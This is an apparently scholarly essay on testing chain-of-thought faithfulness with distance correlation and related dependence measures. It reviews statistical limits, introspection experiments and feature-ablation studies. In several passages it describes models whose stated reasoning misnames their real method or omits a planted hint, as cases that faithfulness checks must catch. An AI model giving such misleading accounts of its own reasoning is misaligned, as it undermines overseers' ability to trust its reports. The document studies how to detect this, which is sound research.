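Most influences don't act on distances so simply, and for those a pdCor of zero is not equivalent to conditional independence. Székely and Rizzo show that either can hold without the other. For example, let $Z_1$, $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ be independent standard normal variables, with $X = Z_1 + Z_3$, $Y = Z_2 + Z_3$ and $Z = Z_3$. Given $Z$, $X$ varies only with $Z_1$ and $Y$ only with $Z_2$, so $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent. But dCor² is 0.2062 between $X$ and $Y$ and 0.4319 between each of them and $Z$, which gives a pdCor of 0.0242. With enough data, a test would reject the hypothesis that pdCor is zero, even though $Z$ contains everything that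 $X$ and $Y$ have in common.

They show the opposite failure with three normal variables, where the correlation is about 0.224 between $X$ and $Y$ and about 0.493 between each of them and $Z$. The pdCor is exactly zero, but the ordinary partial correlation is −0.025, so $X$ and $Y$ are still dependent when $Z$ is fixed.

These errors are small, and an analyst might accept them. Information missing from the question embedding is likely to cause larger ones.

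### Why no general test of conditional independence exists

A different statistic can't remove the difficulty completely. Shah and Peters (2018) proved a limit for continuous variables in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. If a test wrongly rejects conditional independence at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data, then it also detects conditional dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random. This holds for every kind of dependence and every sample size. The limit doesn't apply to plain independence, because a permutation test keeps its false positive rate for any distribution and can still detect dependence.

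Shah and Peters show that for any test and any case of real conditional dependence, there is a conditionally independent case that the test can't distinguish from it. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example. $A$ and $B$ are made by adding the thirtieth decimal digit of a random number $C$ to two unrelated random numbers. Given $C$, $A$ and $B$ are independent. But anyone who doesn't check the thirtieth decimal will find that $A$ and $B$ depend strongly on each other and that $C$ seems irrelevant.

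Changing one digit in a word problem, or reordering the answer options, may barely move the question's embedding but still change both the reasoning text and the activations.

He et al. attribute these tests' frequent false positives in practice to ordinary errors in estimating how the conditioning variable affects each of the other two, rather than to such extreme cases. If the analyst knew those effects exactly, a valid test with real power would exist. When the effects are estimated, the errors for the two variables can be related, and this relation shows up in the test as dependence between the variables themselves.

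Shah and Peters note that the theorem requires a continuous conditioning variable. If $Z$ takes only a few values, an analyst can test plain independence at each value and combine the results. Asking each question many times would meet this condition, and the analyst could then shuffle the runs within each question. But the activations from before the text would be identical within each question, which removes the variation the analyst wanted to study, and the later activations depend on the text by construction.

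### An experiment where the right answer is zero

In *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, Thams and Lundborg (2026) measured how badly the adjustment can fail on text from a language model. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, write a reader's comment and a newsletter summary for each of 3,000 posts from old internet newsgroups. The model wrote the two texts in separate calls, with a randomly assigned persona for the comment, so they are exactly independent given the post.

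Thams and Lundborg then gave each comment and each summary a sentiment score. Across posts, the two scores had an ordinary correlation of 0.516, because gloomy posts tend to get gloomy comments and gloomy summaries. A perfect adjustment for the post would reduce this to zero. Adjusting for an embedding of the post reduced it only to 0.215 with one text encoder and 0.232 with another. For normal variables, a fall in correlation from 0.516 to 0.215 would lower dCor² from about 0.22 to 0.04.

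They also tried the generating model's last-layer activations, averaged over the prompt tokens. These left a correlation of about the same size, whether they kept 64 principal components or 768. The test wrongly rejected conditional independence with every embedding they tried.

They suggest two possible reasons for the failure with the model's own activations. Averaging may lose information that the model can still get from individual tokens, or 3,000 posts may be too few to learn how the activations relate to sentiment. More data would help only with the second problem.

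They also derive the size of the error. When $X$ and $Y$ are independent given the full post, the correlation that remains after adjusting for an embedding is

$$|\lambda|\,\sqrt{R_X^2\,R_Y^2}.$$

Here $R_X^2$ is the share of the leftover variance in $X$ that the full post would explain, $R_Y^2$ is the same for $Y$, and $\lambda$ is the correlation between the two parts that the embedding fails to explain. In the experiment, $\lambda$ was between 0.64 and 0.72. A remaining correlation of 0.215 therefore implies the post could still explain about a third of the leftover variance.

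In the formula, the adjustment's error is zero if the embedding keeps everything relevant to either $X$ or $Y$, or if the missing parts are unrelated. Neither condition is likely to hold for a chain of thought and an activation vector, since the same model produces both from the same question and probably uses many of the same details.

Thams and Lundborg propose a more cautious test, in which the analyst declares in advance how much information the embedding may be missing. When they declared the true amount, the test never rejected wrongly, but it detected only the strongest real dependences. When they declared half that amount, it was wrong almost as often as the uncorrected test. They could calculate the true amount only because they had the model write 20 more comments and summaries for every post.

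This experiment measured the correlation between residuals, and switching to distance correlation probably wouldn't help. Thams and Lundborg show that a measure that captures more kinds of dependence needs the embedding to retain more information. In one of their examples, the residual correlation is correctly zero, but $X$ and $Y$ remain dependent given the embedding because their spreads vary together.

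The same problem makes some published findings hard to interpret. Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text*, tested whether models' summaries of German parliamentary speeches reveal the speaker's party group and gender beyond what the speech itself reveals. They found that the summaries did with every combination of embeddings. This effect could be real, because a model may have memorised speeches from its training data. But their simulations show that information missing from the embedding of the speech can produce false positives, which in some cases become much more frequent as the sample grows.

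### Matching a model's reports with the input alone

Researchers who study introspection, or whether models can report their own internal states, have had to deal with the same common cause. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did better than chance, which looked like evidence that it had access to its own activations.

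Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) checked in *Can LLMs Introspect?* whether the labels could be predicted from the sentences alone. They trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings of the words, before any layer of the model had processed them. For labels based on the main directions of variation in the activations, these classifiers matched or beat the model. Other labels came from a classifier that had learned to detect ethical violations from the activations. The researchers retrained that classifier on randomly shuffled labels, so that its output still depended on the activations but no longer on anything obvious in the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

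They found the same pattern in an experiment on conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt states, such as a prompt claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The labels had three values and described how strongly the activations favoured one of the two beliefs. Llama-3-70B labelled its own support for the learned belief correctly 46% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B 48%. Classifiers that received only the input embeddings of the two relevant words in each example, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 57%.

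This shows that a report can match an internal state closely when both follow from the input. It doesn't prove that the models lack access to their activations, because an arbitrary grouping may be too hard to learn from a few examples even with introspection.

The same control would be useful in the faithfulness test. The analyst could calculate dCor² between the chains of thought and the questions' input embeddings, and compare it with the value for the activations. If the two values were similar, the activations would have added nothing. A higher value for the activations would be harder to interpret, because they contain information about the question in a more processed form, which the text may reflect for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

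### Consistent reports under the wrong name

Even a perfect distance correlation between a model's chain of thought and its activations wouldn't show that the chain of thought is faithful. Suppose a model reaches each answer by calculating, remembering, following a hint or guessing, and its chain of thought always names the wrong method. It claims to have calculated when it followed a hint, to have remembered when it calculated, to have guessed when it remembered, and to have followed a hint when it guessed.

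Suppose the activation vectors for the four methods are all the same distance apart, and so are the embeddings of the four claims. If the model used the same method for two questions, the distance between them is zero in both distance matrices. If it used different methods, the distance is a fixed positive number in each. One matrix is therefore a multiple of the other, so dCor² is exactly 1 even though every explanation is false.

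An honest model would get the same value, because swapping the names of the methods doesn't change the distances within each table. Other measures that test only for dependence have the same limitation, because whether two variables are independent has nothing to do with what their values mean. To detect the false names, the analyst would need to know which activations correspond to calculating and which to following a hint.

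For a single number, ordinary correlation can reveal a reversal that distance correlation cannot. If a model reports a confidence of 9 when its internal confidence is 0, 8 when it is 1, and so on, the ordinary correlation is −1, but dCor² is 1, the same as for accurate reports.

No real model is likely to be this consistent, but Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, found a partial case. They asked eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters to rate their own happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9 during conversations. They compared the ratings with probes, which here are directions in the activations that separate, for example, responses written in a happy mode from those written in a sad one.

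The rating was more closely associated with the probe for its own state than with the other three probes in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. Shuffling the probes among the states gave a slightly lower count. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, a change of one standard deviation in the interest probe went with a change of 0.77 standard deviations in the happiness rating, while the same change in the happiness probe went with a change of only 0.10. Anyone who measured only whether the happiness rating depends on the activations would have found a strong dependence and might have concluded that the model was reporting its happiness.

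Martorell and Bianchi read the probe both over the response before the rating question and just after the question. Among the combinations with a significant positive association, the probe explained an average of only 2.0% of the variance in the ratings before the question, but 13.6% just after it. Asking about the length of the last response shifted the probes about as much as asking about a feeling did. The ratings therefore mostly followed activations that the question had changed, not the state the model was supposed to be reporting.

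## What a near-zero value establishes

A near-zero value seems easier to interpret than a high one. If a faithful text has to vary with the model's computation, a text that doesn't vary with it can't be faithful. But an analyst who reports "a distance correlation near zero" could mean three different things:

- The estimate from this sample of questions is close to zero.
- The population value, which unlimited questions of the same kind would give, is close to zero.
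- The population value is exactly zero, so the text and the activation vector are independent.

The independence theorem applies only if the population value is exactly zero, not if it is 0.001. People often treat the two cases alike. Edelmann and colleagues note in their literature review that practitioners tend to use distance correlation as an informal measure of independence and skip the formal test.

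### No sample proves independence

Failing to reject independence doesn't confirm it, however large the sample. In *BET on Independence*, Zhang (2016) proves this for tests of two continuous variables with a fixed false positive rate. For any such test and any sample size, there is a strongly dependent pair of variables for which the test rejects independence hardly more often than it would for an independent pair.

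Zhang's example starts with all the points $(X, Y)$ on the two diagonals of a square, forming a cross. Each further level divides every square into four smaller squares with a cross in each. At level 4 there are 64 small crosses, and knowing $X$ narrows $Y$ down to 16 possible values, so the variables are still strongly dependent. But the crosses fill the square so evenly that many tests, including kernel-based ones, had practically no power with 20,000 samples, even though a person can see the pattern in a scatterplot.

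Distance correlation will detect any particular dependence if the sample is large enough, but the analyst doesn't know which kind of dependence is present, and so can't know how many questions are enough. Zhang proposes testing independence only up to a chosen resolution, by keeping the first few binary digits of each variable. A null result then applies to a definite set of patterns, but not to finer ones.

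### The same value from 200 questions and from 2,000

Suppose an analyst compares a single number in the text, such as the model's stated confidence in its answer, with an activation vector of 4,096 coordinates and gets a bias-corrected dCor² estimate of 0.003. For simplicity, assume the coordinates are independent and normal with equal variance.

With 200 questions, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.007 if the stated number is independent of the activations. Chance alone would then produce a value of 0.003 or more about a third of the time, so an estimate of 0.003 is consistent with independence. But if the stated number exactly matched one coordinate of the activations, the population value in this model would still be only 0.014, and samples of 200 would give an estimate of 0.003 or less about 7% of the time. At the usual 5% level, the analyst can't rule out either independence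 or an exact match to one coordinate.

With 2,000 questions, the standard deviation under independence falls to about 0.0007, so the same 0.003 is more than four standard deviations above zero. The normal approximation gives a p-value of about 0.00001. Shen and colleagues prove in their work on the chi-square test that only one of the two variables needs to have many dimensions for this approximation, so it is reasonable here. Their more cautious chi-square test gives a p-value of 0.008. Both p-values are strong evidence that the stated number and the activations are dependent.

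The larger sample also rules out a perfect report in this model, since that would have given an estimate close to 0.014. The best fit is a noisy report, in which the stated number has a correlation of about 0.46 with some direction in the activations. Both samples give "a distance correlation near zero", so that phrase is uninformative without the number of questions.

### A small value doesn't limit what a probe can read

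Even if the analyst has enough questions to be certain that the population value is about 0.003, the activations could still completely determine the stated number. A value this small therefore doesn't show that the activations contain little information about that number.

A linear probe is a simple regression that predicts some quantity from the activations. Let the coordinates be independent and normal with variances $\sigma_i^2$, and let the stated number be normal, with correlation $\rho_i$ with coordinate $i$. Given enough data, the probe explains a share $\sum_i \rho_i^2$ of the number's variance. The expansion that gave 0.014 for a perfect report gives, for this more general case,

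$$\mathrm{dCor}^2 \approx \frac{0.89\sum_i \rho_i^2\,\sigma_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}} .$$

Distance correlation multiplies each $\rho_i^2$ by the variance of the coordinate. The probe doesn't, because it can give a low-variance coordinate a large weight. Here are three situations with the same distance correlation:

| Variances of the 4,096 coordinates | What the text's number reports | dCor² | Variance a probe explains |
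|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 100, the rest at 1 | A high-variance coordinate, with correlation 0.1 | 0.003 | 1% |
| All at 1 | One coordinate, with correlation 0.46 | 0.003 | 21% |
| Ten at 100, the rest at 1 | A low-variance coordinate, exactly | 0.003 | 100% |

Shrinking the variance of the reported coordinate further pushes dCor² arbitrarily close to zero, while the probe's fit stays perfect. So no dCor² threshold above zero limits what a probe could recover. If the analyst knew that all the variances were equal, a limit on dCor² would imply one on the probe's performance, but the variances of real activations are very uneven.

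Non-linear relationships can cause the same mismatch without any difference in variance. Székely and Rizzo discuss $X = \sin kU$ and $Y = \sin mU$, where $U$ is a random angle and $k$ and $m$ are different whole numbers. For $k = 1$ and $m = 2$, $Y^2 = 4X^2(1 - X^2)$, so $X$ determines the size of $Y$ exactly, but not its sign. In their simulations, the unsquared distance correlation for such pairs stayed below 1/3, which is about 0.11 on the squared scale. They consider this an advantage of distance correlation because $X$ and $Y$ look quite unrelated in many of these cases, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to know what the activations contain.

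Some researchers proposed protecting private inputs by training a network to minimise the distance correlation between the inputs and its activations, but *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020) showed that the inputs can still be reconstructed precisely.

### What the encoder leaves out

So far we have taken a single number from the text. In the full test, an encoder turns the whole text into an embedding and the analyst picks one activation vector out of thousands, and both steps can lose information.

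If two variables are independent, any function of one is independent of any function of the other. An embedding is a function of the text, and a single activation vector is a function of the whole computation, so dependence between the embedding and the vector implies dependence between the text and the computation. Thams and Lundborg point out that embedding both variables keeps the test valid but may reduce its power.

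Distance correlation can be near zero even when the stated reasoning is accurate, because the text encoder may discard the relevant information. Suppose each chain of thought states whether a hint favoured option A or B and whether the model followed it, with all four combinations equally common, and the activation vector records which option the model chose. The text determines the choice, since following a hint for A or rejecting a hint for B both lead to A. But if the encoder keeps only which option the hint favoured, the embedding is independent of the choice, because the model chooses A half the time and B half the time under either hint. The population dCor² between the embedding and the activation vector is then exactly zero, although every text reports the choice correctly.

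Cutting a text to fit the encoder can do the same, because a sentence beyond the cut has no effect on the embedding, even if it is the one that explains the answer.

An encoder that gives every text a different embedding would avoid the problem in theory, because each embedding would then determine its text, and exact independence between the embeddings would imply independence between the texts. In practice, such an encoder can still store the decisive detail as a tiny difference between two embeddings, which barely changes the distances. The population distance correlation would then be above zero, but too small to distinguish from zero with any realistic sample.

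### If the independence were exact

If none of these problems arises and the text itself is exactly independent of the activation vector, the text carries no information about that vector across questions of this kind. No probe could predict anything about one from the other better than by guessing.

A near-zero value would be very odd for the vector at the end of the question. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that this vector almost surely determines the question, so a text that is independent of the vector is also independent of the question and can't even reflect what the question is about.

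A text that doesn't vary with the question can still be faithful. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) comes close to such a case. It fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices about things such as condos, loans or vacations according to randomly generated attribute weights. For condos, natural light might count for more than quiet surroundings. The models could then report the weights accurately.

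Suppose such a model explains each of 500 condo choices by writing that light counts twice as much as quiet. If those are its weights, the explanation is true every time. But the 500 texts are identical, so dCor² is 0 by definition. If random sampling changes only the wording, the texts vary but are still independent of the activations from before the model started writing.

The argument for the test starts from the premise that a faithful text would have been different if the computation had been different, but distance correlation measures only variation that occurs in the data. When the model follows the same procedure for every question, there is no variation in the procedure for a faithful description to reflect. The analyst could fix this by using one row for each type of decision, each with its own weights, so that an accurate report would vary with the weights. Planting an identical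 hint in every question creates the same problem, because it removes the variation that the test needs.

The analyst may also have saved the vector from the wrong token. If all 500 prompts start with the same instruction, the vector at the end of that instruction is the same in every row, because later tokens can't affect it. This makes dCor² 0 whatever the model writes afterwards.

Measuring at the wrong layer usually gives a small value, not an exact zero. For example, suppose a model multiplies two random numbers between 1 and 96 and correctly writes the remainder after division by 97. The remainder is independent of each factor alone, but the two together determine it. At a layer that represents the factors but not yet the remainder, the written answer depends only on the combination of the two, and distance correlation is worst at detecting this kind of dependence in high dimensions.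 A few layers later, the model may represent the remainder directly, and the same text could get a much higher value.

### How to make a null result informative

A distance correlation of 0.003, reported alone, has too many possible explanations to be very useful. The analyst can rule out several with some extra work, most of it before the main test.

The analyst first fixes the questions, layers, token positions and encoders, and uses one row per question. The report should give the bias-corrected estimate on the squared scale, the number of questions, a permutation p-value and the distance variance of each table. Székely and colleagues show that the sample distance variance is zero only if all observations are identical, so reporting it reveals the cases where dCor² is 0 by definition.

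The next requirement is a positive control, a dependence that the analyst plants to check that the test can detect one. The analyst picks a fact that varies between questions and that a probe can read from the saved activation vectors, such as which option a hint favours. The analyst then adds a sentence to every chain of thought, stating the fact for that question, recomputes the embeddings and reruns the test with the saved vectors unchanged. If the test doesn't detect the planted dependence, it would probably have missed the same information in the model's own words.

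The analyst can adjust the strength of the plant. If a two-valued fact is stated correctly in half of the texts and at random in the other half, the correlation between statement and fact is 0.5. When the dependence is linear and the vectors have many dimensions, this cuts the plant's contribution to dCor² to about a quarter of its full-strength value. The analyst can repeat the test at several strengths to find the weakest plant it detects reliably.

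One planted sentence covers only one kind of dependence. If the test detects a sentence that matches a single direction in the activations, that is no evidence that it would detect combinations of features, given what Zhu and colleagues found about non-linear dependence. A second planted sentence could state whether two features of the activations agree. The test will probably miss this sentence, and if it does, the report should state that the null result doesn't cover such combinations.

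Wang and colleagues compare a model's direct answers with its answers after a chain of thought. They feed the question and the finished chain of thought back into the model in one pass and take the vector at the answer position. That vector depends on the text by construction, so it offers another way to check the test. If an analyst finds no dependence there, the test is too weak, and a null result from any other position is little evidence of independence.

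### Fixing a bound in advance

A high p-value can't show that a dependence is small, because a small sample also produces high p-values. To show that it is small, the analyst has to reverse the roles of the hypotheses. Dette and Kroll (2024), in *Detecting practically significant dependencies in infinite dimensional data via distance correlations*, argue that exact independence is rare anyway, and that the useful question is whether the dependence exceeds some threshold $\Delta$. One of their tests takes

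$$H_0: \mathrm{dCor}^2 \ge \Delta$$

as the hypothesis to reject. If the data reject it, the analyst can treat the variables as approximately independent, with a controlled risk of error. At the 5% level, the test rejects when the estimate is below $\Delta - 9.89\,V$, where $V$ reflects how much the estimate changes when one recalculates it on the first 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of the sample. Their simulations show that this test needs larger samples than the opposite one, which looks for a dependence above $\Delta$.

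Dette and Kroll say the right threshold, $\Delta$, depends on the application. Borrowing one from another field would be a mistake here. With $\Delta = 0.1$, a number that exactly matches one of 4,096 equal-variance coordinates would count as approximately independent of the activations, because its population value is 0.014. It would be better to base the threshold on the planted dependence, for instance by setting $\Delta$ to 0.007, half the value for an exact match.

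For whole embeddings the bound has to be much lower. If the text table has 768 equal-variance columns and only one of them encodes an activation coordinate, dCor² is about 0.0006 even when the report is perfect. Detecting a value that small 80% of the time would take roughly 6,200 questions. When the analyst cares about one claim, such as the stated confidence, it is better to extract it as a number than to embed the whole text.

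Dette and Kroll's test also needs adapting because it uses the plug-in estimate. In the example with 2,000 questions, that estimate would be about 0.04, while the corrected estimate is 0.003, so the test could never establish a bound of 0.007. Using the corrected estimate throughout fixes this, and the theory behind the test still holds in the limit of many questions. But 2,000 questions are far from that limit for a bound this low.

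A practical alternative is to simulate many datasets with a dependence of exactly $\Delta$ and estimate the dependence in each. If the real estimate is lower than 95% of the simulated ones, the analyst can reject a dependence of that kind and size. An ordinary permutation test wouldn't work here, because shuffling produces data with no dependence, and the hypothesis to reject is a dependence of at least $\Delta$.

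In the equal-variance model with $\Delta = 0.007$, the cut-off is about 0.0056 for 2,000 questions. The observed 0.003 is below it, so the analyst can reject a dependence of 0.007. The permutation test also rejects independence for the same data, which is consistent because the dependence is real but smaller than the bound. With 200 questions, the cut-off is about −0.005, so an estimate of 0.003 can't establish the bound. If the true value were zero, about 500 questions would be enough to establish the bound 80% of the time.

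The analyst has to choose $\Delta$ before seeing the result, since otherwise it is easy to pick a bound just above the estimate. Dette and Kroll also describe how to find the lowest bound that the data support. Reporting that bound too lets readers apply their own stricter standard.

Repeating the analysis for several layers and encoders guards against an unlucky choice of either. Suppose the analyst wants to claim that the values for all twelve combinations are below their bounds. All twelve tests must then reject at the 5% level, but they need no correction for multiple tests. If any true value is above its bound, the test for that combination has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting, so the chance of wrongly making the whole claim is also at most 5%. A correction would be needed if the analyst picked out only the lowest of the twelve values.

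### The strongest conclusion

If all of this succeeds, the analyst could write something like this: "Across 2,000 questions of this kind, the model's stated confidence had a dCor² below 0.007 with the activation vectors at the end of the question, in each of the four layers we chose in advance. The same test detected a planted report with a dCor² of 0.007." This would mean that the stated confidence depends less strongly on those vectors than the planted report does, as measured by distance correlation. The result applies only to those questions, layers and positions, and it doesn't show that the text is unfaithful.

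How strongly a near-zero value counts against the text depends on what the text claims. If a model writes "I am 90% confident" for some questions and "I am 40% confident" for others, it claims to report something that varies between questions. Suppose the value is near zero, even though a probe can read from the same vectors how likely the model is to give each answer, and a planted sentence with the correct figure raises the value well above the bound. Then the stated confidence probably isn't a good report of that likelihood. A near-zero value is much weaker evidence against a text that explains a fixed rule or describes a step the model takes at some other layer.

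Even in the confidence example, the analyst has shown only that the text omits something the activations contain. Activations contain much that has no effect on the answer, and a faithful explanation can leave it out. To call the text unfaithful, the analyst would also need evidence that the model used the omitted information to reach its answer.

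## What experiments show about association measures and interventions

Researchers have used close relatives of the proposed test on neural networks, and one group has used distance correlation itself, though not on written reasoning. Others have intervened on models to find which parts of the computation an answer depends on. One experiment used both approaches on the same questions and found that the two kinds of measure hardly agree.

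### Dependence measures already in use

*HIDE and Seek* uses a dependence measure to detect hallucinations, meaning statements that are false or unsupported by the source text. It hypothesizes that when a model hallucinates, the internal representation of its answer depends less on that of the prompt. For each question, the method picks up to 20 key tokens from the prompt and the same number from the answer, takes their activation vectors at a middle layer, and calculates a modified HSIC between the two sets. It treats a low score as a sign of hallucination.

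Across four question-answering datasets, the average AUC for each of the six models was between 0.69 and 0.74, where guessing would score 0.5. On average, the method did about 29% better than the best alternative that also needs only one answer per question. It did about 3% better than the best alternative that needs five answers, and took roughly half the time.

However, the score may not be measuring dependence. HSIC needs pairs, and this method chooses the tokens from the prompt and the answer separately, so nothing connects the third token on one list to the third on the other. The method also changes the usual bias correction so that it works for very short answers, replacing denominators such as $n-1$ and $n-2$ with $n$, the number of tokens selected. The original denominators cancel any constant that all the similarities share, and the new ones don't. If every similarity between different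 tokens is close to 1, the modified score becomes

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[n(n-1) + (n-1)^2 - 2(n-1)^2\Big] = \frac{n-1}{n^2},$$

which depends only on the number of tokens. The six worked examples in the paper's appendix fit this formula almost exactly:

| Answer | Tokens selected | $(n-1)/n^2$ | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heath Ledger | 2 | 0.250 | 0.249 |
| The Nikkei | 4 | 0.188 | 0.187 |
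| The University of California, Los Angeles | 6 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| A sentence naming Jonathan Gilbert | 14 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Ross Bagdasarian, Sr., and further text | 14 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| A sentence about civil disobedience | 19 | 0.050 | 0.049 |

With the original denominators, all six scores would be close to zero. The paper's average threshold for a hallucination is 0.12, and the formula falls below that at eight tokens. Six examples are too few to show what happened in the whole experiment, but the reported scores run from 0 to 0.25, which is also the formula's range. Length alone could predict the labels fairly well, because an answer counts as correct when it closely matches a short reference answer, and a long sentence rarely does. Length would also explain why the choice of layer made almost no difference.

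Even a sound version of this method would be validated only as a detector of wrong answers, not of unfaithful explanations.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, took the last-layer activation vector at each token in the chain of thought and used HSIC to estimate its mutual information with the model's representation of the correct answer. On 100 competition mathematics problems, the estimate was mostly low and steady, with sudden peaks at between 0.5% and 4.8% of tokens, depending on the model. When they decoded the vectors at the peaks into words, they often got "So", "Hmm" and "Wait".

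They then intervened by setting the probability of these words to zero. Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell clearly, but blocking the same number of other tokens had little effect. The fall wasn't steady, partly because a model that couldn't write "Wait" sometimes wrote "But wait" instead.

This experiment supports the claim that such words help models reach correct answers. It doesn't test whether the reasons that follow "Wait" are the model's real reasons, and the dependence measure doesn't take the content of the text into account. The measure also uses the correct answer as its reference point, so a model that faithfully described a mistaken calculation could score low. The values are hard to interpret too. HSIC can't exceed 1 with the Gaussian kernel and the formula that Qian and colleagues give, but their averages reach 4.04, so they must be on some other scale.

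*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses distance correlation to compare the last-layer vectors of 59 scientific models given the same molecules, materials and proteins. Both tables come from neural networks, and each row is a chemical structure instead of a question. Distance correlation agreed well with a measure based on near neighbours. On 1,000 small molecules, models that predicted energy more accurately also had a higher distance correlation with the best model.

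Distance correlation can measure similarity between representations, but a high value is not always a good sign. In the same study, Edamadaka and colleagues found that nearly all the models collapsed onto similar representations with little information when given structures unlike their training data. Global measures, including distance correlation, rated the models as more alike on these structures than on familiar ones.

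To validate a faithfulness test, researchers would need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. These studies instead compared their measures with correct answers, accuracy and other similarity measures.

### Removing the concepts that two answers share

Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of association with causation. They asked whether a model uses the same internal concepts when it answers after a chain of thought as when it answers directly, and whether those concepts produce the answer. They used five models (Llama-3.1-8B, two sizes of Gemma-2 and two of Qwen3) and four datasets covering school mathematics, logic puzzles and two kinds of science question. They kept only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought.

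To find the concepts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. The features often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Chinese place names. For each question and layer, the procedure has four steps:

1. Record the activation vector at the answer position for the direct answer, and again for the answer after the chain of thought.
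2. Convert both vectors into features with the same autoencoder, and list the features that are active in both.
3. Measure the overlap in three ways: the cosine similarity of the two sets of feature strengths, the number of shared features divided by the number active in either, and how strongly the direct answer's features reappear after the chain of thought.
4. Subtract the shared features from the direct answer's activation vector, let the model finish its computation, and record how far the probability of its answer falls. They call this fall $\Delta p$.

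Overlap was generally high, but it was a poor predictor of the causal effect, $\Delta p$. Within each model and dataset, Wang and colleagues divided the questions at the median of cosine similarity and again at the median of $\Delta p$. If the two were unrelated, a question with above-median similarity would have a 50% chance of an above-median $\Delta p$. The actual figure averaged 54%, or 1.08 times the baseline. This ratio, called the lift, ranged from 0.94 to 1.19 across the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Rank correlations between the overlap measures and $\Delta p$ were also weak, averaging between about 0 and 0.2.

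Splitting at the median may hide some of the relationship. The median $\Delta p$ was 1.00 for both Qwen3 models on the easier science questions and 0.01 for Llama on school mathematics. In those cases the split partly separates effects that are almost identical. Still, the lift never exceeded 1.19, even in combinations where $\Delta p$ varied a good deal.

The results for the logic puzzles show how far apart the two kinds of measure can be:

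| Model | Overlap (cosine) | Fall from removing shared features | Fall from removing equally many unshared features | Fall from removing the strongest features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

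Llama had the highest overlap and the smallest causal effect. Some of that gap may come from confidence, since a model that gives its answer a probability of 0.3 can't have a $\Delta p$ above 0.3.

### What the control ablations show

Subtracting any features from an activation vector could damage the computation, so Wang and colleagues ran several controls. They removed the same number of random features that were active in only one of the two passes, then random features that were active only in the direct answer. They also removed enough unshared features to match the size of the original change. The average falls in answer probability ranged from 0.012 to 0.195, which they describe as close to zero. These falls are small compared with the 0.92 for Qwen3-8B on the easier science questions, but not compared with Llama's results. On the same questions, removing shared features lowered Llama's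 answer probability by 0.37, while removing random features active only in the direct answer lowered it by 0.20, more than half as much.

The reverse experiment gave similar results. Keeping only the shared features and deleting everything else restored the models' full original answer probability on average, while keeping equally many random features restored 45%. For Llama, though, random features restored at least 92% on all three multiple-choice datasets. The evidence that shared features matter more than random ones is therefore strong for Qwen3 and rather weak for Llama.

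Removing the strongest features, shared or not, had slightly more effect than removing the shared ones (last column of the table). Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the shared features are important, since nobody selected them for strength. But strong features are probably more likely to be active in both passes, so the shared features may matter because they are strong. The control that matches the size of the change only partly addresses this, because it may need many weak features to equal a few strong ones.

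Some shared features may also have nothing to do with the particular question. When Wang and colleagues kept the features shared on more than 90% of questions and removed only the other shared features, Qwen3's effects stayed the same, but Llama's effect on the logic puzzles dropped to 30% of its original size. Most of that effect had come from features that appear on nearly every question, perhaps because they represent the multiple-choice format.

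The three overlap measures compare two vectors from the same question feature by feature, whereas distance correlation uses the distances between questions. The lift of 1.08 therefore isn't an estimate of how badly distance correlation would do. The finding that two internal states can closely resemble each other without the resemblance mattering to the answer still applies. To get the corresponding figure for distance correlation, an analyst could calculate distance correlation for each of the 20 combinations and compare it with the average $\Delta p$, but 20 points would give only a rough idea.

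A high $\Delta p$ doesn't establish faithfulness either. Suppose a planted hint determines the answer both with and without a chain of thought, and the text never mentions it. The features that represent the hint would be active in both passes. Removing them would greatly lower the answer's probability, so $\Delta p$ would be high even though the explanation left out the real reason. Wang and colleagues found that causally important shared concepts don't always appear in the text. They define what they measure as the reuse of causally important features, which is narrower than faithfulness in the usual sense.

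A low $\Delta p$ can indicate that a model's answer contradicts its stated reasoning. In one case, Gemma-2-2B had to choose the characteristic that people are not born with. It wrote in its chain of thought that people learn skills through experience and that genetics determines height, but then it chose height. $\Delta p$ was 0.16, which is below the model's average of 0.28 on this dataset, but not by enough to single the answer out.

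### Unlearning a step, and testing a named concept

In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek and colleagues (2025) intervene on the model's parameters. They split the chain of thought into steps and train a copy of the model to forget the information in one step. If the copy then gives a different answer, the original model probably relied on that information. Repeating this for every step gives the share of steps that affect the answer.

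Wang and colleagues ran this unlearning method on Llama-3.1-8B with the logic puzzles. On average, removing a step changed the answer for 22% of the steps in a chain, or about two steps in a chain of nine. The method took about 25 minutes per question, compared with about 15 seconds for one $\Delta p$. For 500 questions, unlearning would take nearly nine days on one graphics processor, and $\Delta p$ at a single layer would take about two hours.

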